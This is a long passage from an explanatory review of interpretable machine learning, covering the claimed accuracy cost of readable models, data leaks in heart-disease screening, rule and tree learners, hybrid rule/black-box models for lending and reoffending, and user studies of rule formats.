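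Many papers illustrate this trade-off with a diagram in which accuracy falls steadily as models become easier to understand. Rudin points out that a well-known version, from a funding call by the American defence research agency DARPA, plots no real data. She calls it a myth that the trade-off is unavoidable, and argues that this belief has kept many researchers from trying to build a readable model. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) likewise remarks that simple, accurate models exist for many real-world datasets.

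The diagram is still used despite the criticism. In *SR4-Fit*, Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026) cite examples from fields including ecology and fraud detection, then draw their own to show where their rule learner belongs. They report that it is competitive with black boxes on 14 datasets. A lender would need to know how many points of accuracy separate it from the black boxes, and how many rules it uses.

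### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, the readable model and the black box need the same amount of tuning. In the test of the Mixture of Decision Trees, for example, unequal tuning favoured the readable model. The readable model also needs a size limit, since a tree with thousands of leaves might match a forest's accuracy without being any easier to read.

A single split of the data into training and test cases can mislead as well. Suppose two equally good models disagree on 100 of 1,000 test applicants. Chance decides which of them is right more often on those 100, so the difference between their measured accuracies has a standard error of

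$$\frac{\sqrt{100}}{1000} = 0.01,$$

or one percentage point. A one-point gap on one such test set is therefore weak evidence, and researchers repeat the test on several splits.

The model must also use only features that are available when it makes a prediction. A common bank marketing dataset includes the length of the sales call, which the bank learns only after the call ends. A model that uses it will look accurate in a test but be useless for deciding whom to call. Such a feature is called a leak, and it can matter far more than the choice of model.

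### Leaks in heart-disease screening

Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured this effect in an American health survey. They used models to identify which of 442,067 respondents had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack. Published models for this kind of survey tend to reach an AUC of about 0.89 out of 1. But the usual features include an earlier diagnosis of coronary heart disease and a chest scan, and people often get both because of a heart attack.

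The team trained ten kinds of model with and without these two features. They tuned the models on separate validation data and averaged the results over five splits. The table shows five of the ten.

| Model | All 39 features | Without the two leaks | 15 self-reported features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
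| Random forest | 0.8907 | 0.8407 | 0.8178 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| TabICL (tabular foundation model) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

Removing the two leaks lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. The best and worst of the ten models then differed by 0.0045, less than a tenth of that drop. The models had been even closer before, within 0.0028 of one another, although Bin Tareaf and colleagues write that removing the leaks "collapsed" them into a narrow band. The leaks raised all the scores by about the same amount and didn't hide a difference between readable and opaque models.

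The explainable boosting machine, whose curves a person can read, had an AUC 0.001 below that of the best black box. Before the test, the team had set 0.005 as the largest loss they would accept, and the model stayed within that limit against every competitor. It also scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took over 19 minutes on a graphics processor. When the team applied the trained models unchanged to the next year's survey, their AUCs shifted by at most 0.002.

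The readable model and the boosted trees also had similarly unequal errors, which an overall score can hide. With one threshold for everyone, the detection rate was 12.8 points lower for women than for men with the explainable boosting machine, and 12.7 points lower with XGBoost. The team nearly closed the gap by editing the readable model's curves, but separate thresholds for women and men worked about as well and can also be used with a black box.

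None of the ten models was a rule set or a single tree. An additive model can raise a person's predicted risk slightly with each year of age, whereas a short list of rules can only change it in a few steps. The near-zero loss of accuracy in this survey is therefore evidence about additive models, and a small rule model might have lost more.

### Thirty datasets and a limit on rules

Rule models lose more accuracy in an August 2026 benchmark. In *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested their learner, FERL, on 30 public datasets and averaged accuracy over five test folds for each dataset.

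| Model | Size | Average accuracy | Gap to the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | | 86.6% | |
| Gradient boosting | | 85.6% | 1.0 |
| FERL, deep version | 143 rules | 83.2% | 3.4 |
| Logistic regression | | 81.1% | 5.5 |
| FIGS (a sum of small trees) | 28 leaves | 80.6% | 6.0 |
| NeuRules | 19 rules | 79.3% | 7.3 |
| FERL, compact version | 6 rules | 77.8% | 8.8 |

How much accuracy is lost depends on what counts as readable. A person can follow one decision of the 143-rule model but would struggle to take in all of it. The models with fewer than 30 rules or leaves are 6 to 9 points less accurate than the forest. But a larger model doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. CART, a standard tree learner, used 175 leaves on average and reached only 79.8%.

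FERL's rules also take more arithmetic than the loan table. Their conditions are fuzzy, so a person can satisfy one partly. For each split, the learner draws many random resamples of the training data and finds the best threshold in each. The median becomes the threshold $\theta$, and the spread of the thresholds determines a half-width $h$. The condition "$x$ is low" then holds to the degree

$$\mu(x) = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{\theta + h - x}{2h}\right)\right).$$

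If the debt threshold is 40% with a half-width of 5 points, an applicant with a debt of 42% has low debt to a degree of 0.3 and high debt to a degree of 0.7. FERL treats the two leaves as two pieces of evidence and weights each by the degree to which the applicant satisfies it. If 90% of past borrowers with low debt repaid, compared with 20% of those with high debt, combining the evidence gives a weight of 0.26 to approval, 0.49 to refusal and 0.25 to "don't know". Approval is still possible because its weight plus the "don't know" weight exceeds the weight of refusal, so the model abstains, or refuses if it has to choose.

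The accuracies in the table come from such forced choices. When FERL's deep version was allowed to return several labels, it returned only one in 74% of cases.

The average gap also doesn't show how much results differ between datasets. Each model's accuracy varies by 10 to 14 points from one dataset to another, and the gap itself varied widely in the smaller test of the Mixture of Decision Trees.

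### Tabular foundation models

The strongest black box may also be more accurate than a forest. Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on a huge number of other tables, often synthetic ones. A user gives the network labelled cases along with the new ones, and it predicts the missing labels without further training.

According to *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026), the first version of the foundation model TabPFN handled tables of up to 1,000 rows, the second handled up to 10,000, and TabPFN-2.5 handles 50,000 and matches complex ensembles tuned for four hours. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compared their rules with forests, boosted trees and a neural network, but not with a foundation model, so the gaps in their benchmark could be larger against the best current black box. In the heart-disease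 survey, however, the foundation model TabICL was only 0.0001 ahead of CatBoost.

Miftachov and colleagues also tried to make a foundation model more transparent. In their version, every prediction is a weighted average of the labels in the training table, so a lender could show Ben the past borrowers who counted most towards his refusal. On 55 datasets, it performed about as well as existing foundation models, so this kind of transparency sacrifices little accuracy. But a neural network determines which borrowers resemble Ben, and the weights don't show why those borrowers count as similar. Ben also can't learn from them what level of debt would get him a loan.

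### Finding better small trees

Small trees lose some accuracy because of the learning algorithm, not their size. The usual algorithm is greedy, meaning it picks the best single test, splits the data and repeats. Suppose that new borrowers repay small loans but not large ones, while established borrowers repay large loans but not small ones. If the four groups are equally large, splitting on either history or loan size alone leaves branches in which half the borrowers repay. Neither test improves the prediction on its own, so a greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing either, although the two together predict every case.

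An optimal learner avoids this by considering whole trees, but the number of possible trees grows very quickly with depth. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, combine the two approaches. Their algorithm, SPLIT, minimizes the error rate plus a penalty $\lambda$ for every leaf. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf has to lower the error rate by more than one point. For a tree of depth five, SPLIT works as follows:

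1. Search over combinations of tests for the top two levels, skipping those that provably can't win.
2. Complete each candidate greedily, so that its score reflects a full tree.
3. Keep the top two levels that lead to the best score.
4. Replace the greedy subtrees below them with optimal ones.

This lookahead works because a bad choice near the top affects many cases, while greedy choices near the leaves are usually close to the best. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues checked this by listing the near-optimal trees for six datasets. The tests in those trees generally matched the greedy choice more often at lower levels.

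For trees of depth five, SPLIT's running time grows with the cube of the number of predicates, whereas a full search's running time can grow with the fifth power. On bicycle rental data, the full search took about 1,000 seconds and SPLIT about 10, and they scored similarly on unseen cases. A simpler variant took about one second. In the worst case, a greedy tree can provably be barely better than a coin toss on data where SPLIT is almost perfect.

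Typical gains are smaller. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues cite earlier studies in which optimal trees beat greedy ones by one to two points on average, and by up to ten on some datasets. The average gain would close only part of a six-point gap to a forest.

### Adult, COMPAS and FICO

Researchers often test readable models on the Adult (income), COMPAS (reoffending) and FICO (credit risk) datasets. But the error rates from different studies are rarely comparable, and several recent studies compare readable models only with one another.

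*Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy a tree loses under two restrictions. In a falling tree, the leaves along any path go from high risk to low risk, so a doctor who follows the tree reaches the most urgent patients after few questions. A falling rule list has the same order but no branching. The paper also tests TreeFARMS, which finds all near-optimal small trees without requiring this order. The table shows error rates on unseen cases, averaged over five splits and over all the near-optimal models found.

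| Dataset | Small trees (TreeFARMS) | Falling trees | Falling rule lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 22.7% | 20.4% | 29.0% |
| COMPAS | 33.0% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| FICO | 29.6% | 29.2% to 29.6% | 31.2% |
| Car quality | 14.1% | 14.1% | 37.6% |
| Mushrooms (edible or poisonous) | 0.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |

On COMPAS and FICO, even the most restricted form loses only about two points. On the car data it loses more than 23.

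The Adult row shows why tuning matters. Every falling tree is also an ordinary tree, so a search over ordinary trees should be able to do at least as well on the training data. TreeFARMS probably has the higher error because it penalizes every leaf, while the penalty for falling trees applies only to nodes where both branches continue.

The Adult figures also aren't comparable with a boosted ensemble's error from another study. In the original data, predicting the more common label for everyone gives an error of about 24%, so a rule list that minimizes errors shouldn't reach 29%. The researchers probably balanced the two labels first, as Babbar, McTavish and colleagues did for SPLIT, which makes the task harder.

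In one comparison on matching test cases from Adult, JRip's rules were probably slightly more accurate than the forest, though they were trained on more data. Choosing the transparent model therefore lost little or no accuracy in that test and may have gained some, but a well-tuned boosted ensemble might have been more accurate than either.

### Rules written by language models

Language models that write code offer another way to find accurate rules. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, built a system called CLIPPER that asks such a model for one rule at a time:

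1. Draw up to 100 training cases, favouring those that the existing rules get wrong.
2. Ask the language model for a rule, which it writes as a short Python function.
3. Test the rule on all the training cases and give it a weight.
4. Increase the weight of the cases that are still wrong, and repeat.

If a rule covers positive cases with a total weight of $p$ and negative cases with a total weight of $q$, its own weight is about $\frac12 \ln(p/q)$. A rule with $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$ therefore gets 0.55. To classify an applicant, a reader starts with a default weight, adds the weight of each rule that applies, and checks whether the total is positive. These predictions don't use the language model.

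The steps come from SLIPPER, a 1999 learner that finds each rule with an ordinary search. The table gives average error rates on seven datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and FICO, over ten random training samples of each size.

| How the rules are made | 100 training cases | 600 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, one rule at a time | 24.8% | 22.8% | 22.2% |
| Language model, all rules at once | 25.4% | 24.1% | 24.2% |
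| SLIPPER | 26.2% | 22.4% | 21.3% |

The language model does better when data is scarce, but the older search overtakes it as the data grows. A version of CLIPPER that also received statistics about the best single conditions beat SLIPPER at every data size except 2,000 cases. The rule models stayed short, with a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules depending on the version and the amount of data.

Part of the advantage comes from information the language model learned in training. When Kumar and colleagues replaced all the names in the tables with meaningless identifiers, the error with 250 training cases rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. The useful information could be general, such as that education tends to raise income, but it could also come from the Adult data itself, which would be another kind of leak. On a set of economics abstracts with labels published after the model's training ended, CLIPPER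 still had a lower error than SLIPPER, at 6.9% against 8.4%. Memorized labels are therefore an unlikely explanation for the advantage on text, but they could still contribute to it on the older tables.

Kumar and colleagues removed call length from the bank data and the COMPAS scores from the COMPAS data, so these obvious leaks can't explain the results. However, the comparison was with other rule and tree learners, so the study shows that readable models are still improving, but not how close their accuracy is to a black box's. SLIPPER's error was still falling at 2,000 cases, a small fraction of the rows in Adult.

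### Why noisy data may favour simple models

Semenova, Rudin and Parr give a general reason to expect a small accuracy gap on many problems. They study the Rashomon set, which contains all the models in a class whose loss is within a small margin of the best. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. *Falling Trees* cites their work among proofs that simpler models with competitive accuracy exist for noisy tabular data.

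A short calculation shows why noise helps. Suppose that every applicant has the same chance $\rho$, below one half, of doing the opposite of what the best possible model predicts. A simpler model that differs from the best one on a share $d$ of applicants then has an error rate of

$$\rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,d.$$

If the simpler model differs from the best model on 10% of applicants, its accuracy is ten points lower when there is no noise. With $\rho = 0.3$, the best model is wrong 30% of the time and the simpler one 34%, a four-point loss. With $\rho = 0.45$, the loss is only one point. A margin of four points would therefore exclude the simpler model on clean data but include it at both noise levels.

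The calculation relies on two assumptions. The first is that some simple model is close to the best one. This assumption fails on Monks2, an artificial dataset in which a case is positive if exactly two of its six features have their first value. A small tree can't express this rule, even though a person can state it in one sentence. In the tests by Babbar, Boner and colleagues, both kinds of tree misclassified about 44% of cases. So a high error rate can mean that the models are too simple, even if the labels contain no noise.

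The other assumption is that the noise is spread evenly. If the simpler model differs from the best one mainly on clear-cut applicants, each of those differences adds almost one error, however noisy the remaining cases are.

Counts of near-optimal trees give only mixed support. Babbar, Boner and colleagues found an average of 1,248 near-optimal falling trees for COMPAS and 538 for FICO, which both have high error rates, but only one for the much cleaner mushroom data. However, they counted a tree as near-optimal if its loss was within 1% of the lowest loss, so noisier datasets got a wider margin. The Adult dataset also had only one such tree, despite an error rate of about 20%.

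The pattern changes when the margin is fixed at one point. The faster search by Babbar, McTavish and colleagues found 27 near-optimal trees for COMPAS, 528 for FICO and 850 for a spam dataset on which small trees misclassify only about 10% of cases. These counts don't refute the argument, because the spam data has twice as many predicates as COMPAS and so allows many more trees. The argument depends on how varied the good models are and whether a simple one is among them, and a raw count can't show either.

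The 30-dataset benchmark is stronger evidence against any general claim that simple models are as accurate as complex ones. The six-rule model trailed the forest by almost nine points on average, so it can't have been near the best on most of those datasets. Even where a good simple model exists, a learner still has to find it, so better search methods such as SPLIT matter.

The heart-disease survey fits the argument better, since ten very different models performed almost equally well. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because the two leaks made the outcome easier to predict, yet the gap between models was slightly smaller with them. Both leaks were simple facts that any model could use, so a complex model had little extra to gain from them.

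### What this means for two-level models

Almost none of this evidence comes from two-level rule models. The main exception is the Mixture of Decision Trees, whose two-feature version trailed a large forest by four points on average. The tests of MUSE measured only its fidelity to a black box.

The results for trees apply to one type of two-level model, in which a small tree defines the regions and another small tree labels the cases in each, because the whole model is a single tree. For example, SPLIT with a lookahead of two levels first divides the data into up to four regions and then fits a small tree in each. A reader could treat the top two levels as the outer level and the subtrees as the inner models. An optimal tree of the same depth and number of leaves is at least as accurate on the training data as a two-level model of this type, so nesting alone gives the model no advantage in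 accuracy.

This limit doesn't apply to linear gates or two-level decision sets, because a small tree can only approximate a linear gate's sloping boundaries, and a few overlapping rules can require a much deeper tree. For both, the accuracy lost to transparency has to be measured directly, by training and testing the model on the same splits as a boosted ensemble and a single optimal tree.

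## Can a model be transparent for some cases and opaque for others?

A lender can use rules for applicants where they are about as accurate as its black-box ensemble, and use the ensemble for everyone else. Researchers call this a hybrid model. The rules decide the cases they cover, so they are part of the classifier rather than an explanation of the black box. The lender has to weigh accuracy against rule coverage, which in a hybrid is the share of cases the rules decide.

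### Hybrid Rule Sets

*Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019) introduced Hybrid Rule Sets, which have separate rules for the positive and negative labels. The model checks each case against the positive rules first, then against the negative rules if no positive rule applies. If no negative rule applies either, a black box classifies the case.

The loan table becomes a hybrid if the lender replaces the default with its ensemble. Rule B1 still approves Ana, and rule A2 still refuses Ben. Chloe (3-year history, 50% debt, no missed payment) matches no rule, so she now gets the ensemble's decision instead of an automatic refusal. Rule A1 still guarantees her the loan if she pays her debt down to 40%.

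Training requires the true labels and the black box's predictions, but no access to its workings. The learner looks for the rule set $R$ that solves

$$\min_R \; \text{error}(R) + \theta_1\,\text{size}(R) - \theta_2\,\text{coverage}(R),$$

where the error is that of the whole hybrid. Wang measures size by the number of rules. Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hybrid Predictive Models*, count the conditions in the rules instead.

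Suppose the rules cover 400 of 1,000 cases:

| | Cases | Black box alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by rules | 400 | 93% (28 errors) | 92% (32 errors) |
| Not covered | 600 | 84% (96 errors) | 84% (96 errors) |
| All | 1,000 | 87.6% (124 errors) | 87.2% (128 errors) |

The lender loses 0.4 points of accuracy, and 40% of its decisions become readable. The loss is always the coverage multiplied by the accuracy gap on the covered cases, here 0.4 × 1 point. The rules' 92% accuracy is higher than the black box's overall 87.6% only because the rules handle easier cases. A fair comparison needs both models' accuracy on the same cases.

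With three rules and $\theta_1 = 0.001$, the hybrid scores $0.128 + 0.003 - 0.4\,\theta_2$, and the black box alone scores 0.124. The learner selects the model with the lower score, which is the hybrid when $\theta_2$ is above 0.0175. At $\theta_2 = 0.02$, the lender is willing to give up 0.02 percentage points of accuracy for each percentage point of coverage.

The search uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution so that it doesn't get stuck:

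1. Mine frequent combinations of conditions as candidate rules, and start with no rules at all.
2. At random, delete a rule, add a rule, or pick a misclassified case and try to correct it. If a rule mislabels the case, the usual remedy is to delete that rule. If the black box mislabels it, the learner adds a rule that covers the case.
3. Keep the change if it improves the score. Otherwise keep it with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.
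4. After a fixed number of steps, return the best rule set found.

The learner can discard small candidate rules in advance. A rule that covers $s$ of $N$ cases can correct at most $s$ errors and add at most $s$ cases to the coverage, so it improves the score by at most $s(1+\theta_2)/N$, which has to exceed $\theta_1$. Both papers print a stricter threshold, $s \ge N\theta_1$ for positive rules, which can exclude useful rules. With 1,000 cases, $\theta_1 = 0.01$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$, it excludes a rule that covers eight cases, even if the rule corrects eight of the black box's errors and would improve the score by 0.002.

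### How much coverage is free?

Wang looked for the highest coverage a hybrid could reach without losing accuracy on test cases. The ranges below are for three kinds of tree ensemble, except for the reviews, where the black box was a neural network.

| Dataset | Black-box accuracy | Coverage without loss |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile delinquency | 90% to 91% | 61% to 82% |
| Credit-card default | 82% | 89% to 91% |
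| Reoffending | 69% to 74% | 65% to 82% |
| Readmission of diabetes patients | 64% | 10% to 26% |
| Yelp reviews (positive or negative) | 76% | 43% |

No hybrid needed more than five rules. The figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Wang seems to have used the test results to pick the models with the highest free coverage. High coverage can also mean that the black box adds little. About 78% of the customers in the credit-card data did not default, so the ensembles were only four points more accurate than a model that predicts "no default" for everyone.

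Wang and Lin plotted accuracy against coverage for four datasets. On census income data, accuracy stayed nearly flat until the rules covered 50% of cases, which took only four or five conditions. On the juvenile data, accuracy rose slightly until the rules covered about 80% of cases, then dropped quickly. For predicting who accepts a shopping coupon and whom the New York police will frisk, accuracy fell steadily as coverage grew. How many cases the rules can cover without losing accuracy therefore depends on the dataset, and a lender has to measure it on its own applicants.

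High coverage can also reduce accuracy substantially. Wang trained a neural network on 51,228 medical fundraising campaigns, using daily data from each campaign's first week, and it predicted failure with 96% accuracy. The hybrid's rules could use only what was known at launch. With seven rules, the hybrid reached 82% coverage but only 77% accuracy. If the network stayed 96% accurate on the remaining cases, the rules were right about 73% of the time, though they made their predictions a week earlier. One rule, which readers can see and question, predicts failure for every campaign launched in June. The data ends in June 2018, so the rule may partly reflect campaigns that had not yet finished.

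A hybrid should also be compared with models that are readable for every case. In a study of 12,907 patients, Wang and Lin predicted who would develop cardiovascular disease within ten years. A linear model with 19 weights had a higher AUC than some hybrids whose rules covered less than half of the patients. Anyone comfortable adding up 19 weighted features has no reason to choose those hybrids.

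### Companion rule lists

A Hybrid Rule Set fixes the coverage during training, whereas the companion rule list in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) lets the user choose it. The list is ordered, and each rule comes with two predictions, its own and the black box's. A user who wants high accuracy follows only the first rule or two and uses the black box for the remaining cases, while a user who wants more readable decisions goes further down the list.

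One of the rule lists predicts juvenile delinquency. The last column combines the accuracy gaps of all the rules used so far, weighting each gap by the number of cases its rule covers.

| Rules used | Total coverage | Accuracy of the last rule added | Black box on the same cases | Overall accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0 points |
| 2 | 90.3% | 66.0% | 69.7% | 0.2 points |
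| 3 | 97.1% | 61.8% | 67.3% | 0.6 points |
| 4 | 99.7% | 52.4% | 71.4% | 1.1 points |

The overall loss stays small even with all four rules, but it is concentrated among a few children. The last rule covers 2.6% of children, and for them it is barely better than a coin toss and 19 points worse than the black box, so a sensible user would stop after the third rule.

Since nobody knows in advance where a user will stop, the learner maximizes the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage. If the first $m$ rules have a coverage of $T_m$ and give the hybrid an accuracy of $A_m$, the objective is

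$$\frac12 \sum_{m=1}^{M} (A_m + A_{m-1})(T_m - T_{m-1}) \; - \; \alpha M,$$

where $T_0$ is zero, $A_0$ is the black box's accuracy and $\alpha$ is the penalty for each of the $M$ rules. Adding a rule at the end always increases the area, so unless the penalty is high, the learner tends to extend the list to almost everyone.

Pan and colleagues compared their companion rule lists with lists from CORELS and SBRL, two learners that don't use the black box. With a random forest as the black box, the companion lists had the largest area under the curve of accuracy against coverage on seven of eight datasets. The area was up to 0.024 larger than with CORELS, or roughly 2.4 points of accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. Information about where the black box is accurate therefore helps in choosing which cases the rules should cover first.

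Pan and colleagues also asked 154 people to choose between a rule and a black box of varying accuracy. About 80% accepted a relative accuracy loss of up to 4% to get a rule, and at least 30% still chose the rule at a loss of 25%. Most participants were students and their answers had no consequences, so a bank or hospital might choose differently. Letting users choose case by case is also risky, because a loan officer who sees two predictions for the same applicant can pick the one that supports a decision they have already made.

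### Setting a minimum coverage

In both methods, coverage depends heavily on chance. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, reran the Hybrid Rule Set learner with the same settings but different random seeds and got very different coverage. With companion lists on the Adult income data, half of the runs produced no model with coverage between 25% and about 50%, so a user who wanted at least 25% had to accept about 50%.

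Their own method, HybridCORELS, makes the minimum coverage a strict requirement. It builds on CORELS, which searches through all ordered lists of the candidate rules and skips any extension of a partial list that provably can't beat the best list so far. If $E_r$ is the number of errors the rules make on the cases they cover, and $E_b$ the number the black box makes on the rest, the search solves

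$$\min_r \; \frac{E_r + E_b}{N} + \lambda\,|r| \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \text{coverage}(r) \ge c.$$

Here $|r|$ is the number of rules. A much smaller term, not shown, breaks ties in favour of higher coverage.

This version starts from a finished black box, so the rules can take over cases where it makes mistakes. A second version learns the rules first. It replaces $E_b$ with the fewest errors any model could make on the uncovered cases, such as errors caused by identical records with different labels. The black box then trains on all the data, but each uncovered case counts $e^{\alpha}$ times as much as a covered one (about 2.7 times at $\alpha = 1$). This weighting raised the black box's accuracy on uncovered cases by up to 2.3 points, though too much weighting led to overfitting when there were few such cases.

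On the Adult data and on employment records for about 203,000 Texans, HybridCORELS reached about 70% coverage with the same accuracy as the black box alone. On the COMPAS data, learning the rules first gave a hybrid that was more accurate than its black box. Ferry and colleagues suggest that simple rules overfit less. They also derive a bound on the error that is tightest at an intermediate coverage, but warn that it is too loose to predict the best coverage for a real dataset.

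The list is guaranteed to be optimal only for the training data and the candidate rules. There were at most 300 candidates, each either a rule with one or two conditions or the negation of such a rule. The guarantee also holds only if the search finishes, and Ferry and colleagues stopped it after an hour or when it ran out of memory. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that CORELS can handle hundreds of thousands of cases but only a modest number of features, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features.

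### A gate in front of the black box

A gate can also send cases that are simple enough to a readable model. In the hierarchical version of Ismail and colleagues' Interpretable Mixture of Experts, a first gate sends each case either to a trained neural network or to a mixture of readable experts. Within the mixture, a second gate assigns the case to one expert, as in the single-level version. Training adds a penalty proportional to the average weight that the first gate gives to the network, and raising this penalty sends more cases to the readable experts.

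The table shows the results for the Rossmann store sales, where a lower error is better.

| Gates | Readable experts | Share sent to them | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | | 0% | 458 |
| Linear | Linear models | 18% | 453 |
| Linear | Soft trees | 40% | 487 |
| Neural | Linear models | 32% | 507 |
| Neural | Soft trees | 43% | 452 |

With neural gates and soft trees, the model sends 43% of cases to readable experts without losing accuracy. But neural gates are unreadable, so a reader can't tell why a case went to a readable expert. With linear gates, a reader can check this, but at a similar coverage the error is 6% higher than the network's. The only version with readable gates and no loss of accuracy covers just 18% of cases. Even in that version, the reader has to follow two gates and a formula, whereas a Hybrid Rule Set uses the same few rules to select a case and to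 label it.

### Training a network to resemble small trees

Another approach leaves every decision to a neural network but trains it to be easier to explain. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) start with regions that experts define, such as surgical and medical patients. They aim to train the network so that a small decision tree can copy it closely in each region. The regions resemble the outer level of a two-level rule model and the trees resemble its inner models, but the trees are surrogates for the network.

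To measure how complex the network is in region $r$, the method trains a tree on the network's predictions there and counts the tests that an average case passes through. With this average path length written as $\text{APL}_r$, the basic objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}\bigl(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\bigr) + \lambda \max_r \text{APL}_r(\theta).$$

The penalty uses the maximum path length because it falls only if the most complicated region gets simpler. A sum could also fall if the network simplified the wrong region. If two regions have path lengths of 2 and 8, cutting the 2 to zero lowers the sum as much as cutting the 8 to 6. The network could then give everyone in the simple region the same label and stay complicated in the other.

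Penalizing one region at a time made training about nine times longer, because two regions could alternate as the most complex. Wu and colleagues therefore spread the penalty over the few most complex regions with a function called sparsemax, which gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 to regions with path lengths of 5, 4.6 and 2. Path lengths also change in jumps as the network changes, which ordinary training can't handle, so the method trains a small extra network for each region to estimate the path length smoothly from the main network's weights.

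Wu and colleagues tested the method on two medical tasks. For intensive-care patients, the network predicted the use of four treatments, including ventilation and sedation, with regions based on level of illness or type of care unit. For people with HIV, it predicted 15 outcomes related to drug response, with regions based on how weak the immune system was. When the trees had to be short, the regional penalty usually gave more accurate networks than a penalty on one tree for all patients.

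An intensive-care doctor confirmed that the trees for ventilation used mental status, a key factor. The doctor also suggested new regions based on illness and ventilation together. For one high-risk group of HIV patients, another doctor preferred the network's tree to a tree trained directly on that group's data, because its tests captured more genetic information about the virus. Two specialists' opinions show that the trees can be useful, but not how often they are.

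The trees agreed with the network on 90.0% of predictions in intensive care and 89.7% for HIV. The network still makes the predictions, and the trees only approximate it. A stronger penalty increases this agreement but lowers the network's accuracy. Wu and colleagues don't want perfect agreement, because the network could then do nothing that the trees can't.

Given 1,000 patients, such trees provide an explanation for each, but about 100 of the explanations give the wrong label. A hybrid with 40% coverage gives exact reasons for 400 patients and none for the other 600.

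### The cases that stay opaque

The main objection to hybrids is that they may be readable where it matters least. The learner uses rules for the cases that simple conditions can settle and leaves the harder ones to the black box. In the example with 1,000 cases, the black box makes 96 of the hybrid's 128 errors.

A more specific concern is that some published hybrids have rules for only one of the two outcomes. One of Wang's hybrids for the juvenile data has a single rule, which covers 78% of the children and predicts that they won't commit an offence, so every prediction that a child will offend comes from the black box. A hybrid by Wang and Lin for the census data likewise has rules only for people with low incomes. A lender with a similar model could explain most of its approvals but none of its refusals.

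Coverage can also differ between groups of people. Ferry and colleagues print a hybrid for COMPAS with three rules:

- no earlier crimes and an age of at least 30: won't reoffend
- more than five earlier crimes and an age of 24 to 30: will reoffend
- one to three earlier crimes and an age of at least 30: won't reoffend

The rules cover 42.7% of defendants, and a random forest classifies the rest. The rules cover nobody under 24, so all defendants under that age get an opaque prediction.

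Defenders of hybrids can reply that this split is explicit. Anyone can find the gap for young defendants by reading three rules, without access to the forest. An auditor can also count how many refusals, women or new borrowers the rules cover. Ferry and colleagues add that experts could certify the rules once and then concentrate on the remaining decisions. At 70% coverage, a committee would check 300 decisions out of 1,000 instead of all of them. It would still have to judge those 300 without knowing the black box's reasons. Post-hoc explanations can help, but they are no more faithful here than for any other black box.

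The split also lets the lender test whether the black box is worth keeping, by training a readable model on the uncovered cases and comparing the two there. If the readable model classified 83% of the 600 uncovered cases correctly, compared with 84% for the black box, making every decision readable would lower overall accuracy by another 0.6 points, which some lenders would accept.

If the black box is clearly better on those cases, the lender can still require the rules to cover some of them. HybridCORELS checks the minimum coverage only when it finds a list with a better score, so a developer could add separate minimums for young applicants or refusals in the same way. The rules would then have to handle harder cases, so the hybrid would probably lose some accuracy.

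## Which do people understand better?

Researchers test both rule tables and explanations on people, because a table that looks readable may still confuse them and a vague explanation may satisfy them. The most direct evidence comes from small studies of MUSE and of the Interpretable Mixture of Experts, which both favour the more readable form. Larger experiments on simpler models are less favourable to transparency.

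### What the experiments measure

Suppose a loan officer has the loan table, or an explanation of the lender's ensemble. A researcher can test the officer in several ways:

- Ask a question about the model, such as whether a missed payment ever matters to someone with a 6-year credit history.
- Describe a new applicant and ask what the model will decide (forward simulation), or ask what change would reverse a decision (counterfactual simulation).
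- Ask which explanation the officer prefers or trusts.
- Ask the officer to approve or refuse past applicants, and compare the answers with who repaid.

Asking people which explanation they prefer can't replace testing how well they understand it. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports preliminary results from an experiment in which participants found a transparent explanation more understandable than a Shapley explanation, but scored higher on the comprehension test with the Shapley explanation. Explanations also made participants feel better able to act on a decision, yet their scores on a test of this hardly changed. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey by Rong and colleagues found inconsistent results across user studies and attributed this mainly to differences in how researchers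 ran them.

### The three MUSE studies

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their nested rules on people in three studies. All the explanations described the same neural network, which predicted depression from health records.

In the first study, each of 33 participants saw one of three rule formats and answered five questions. For one question, participants had to say whether the rules guaranteed the label "healthy" for a 65-year-old woman and, if not, what else would have to be true. In the second study, 11 people answered the same five questions with customized nested rules, whose outer conditions used the features in the question.

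| Format | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Nested rules | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Flat decision set | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Decision list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| Nested rules, customized | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

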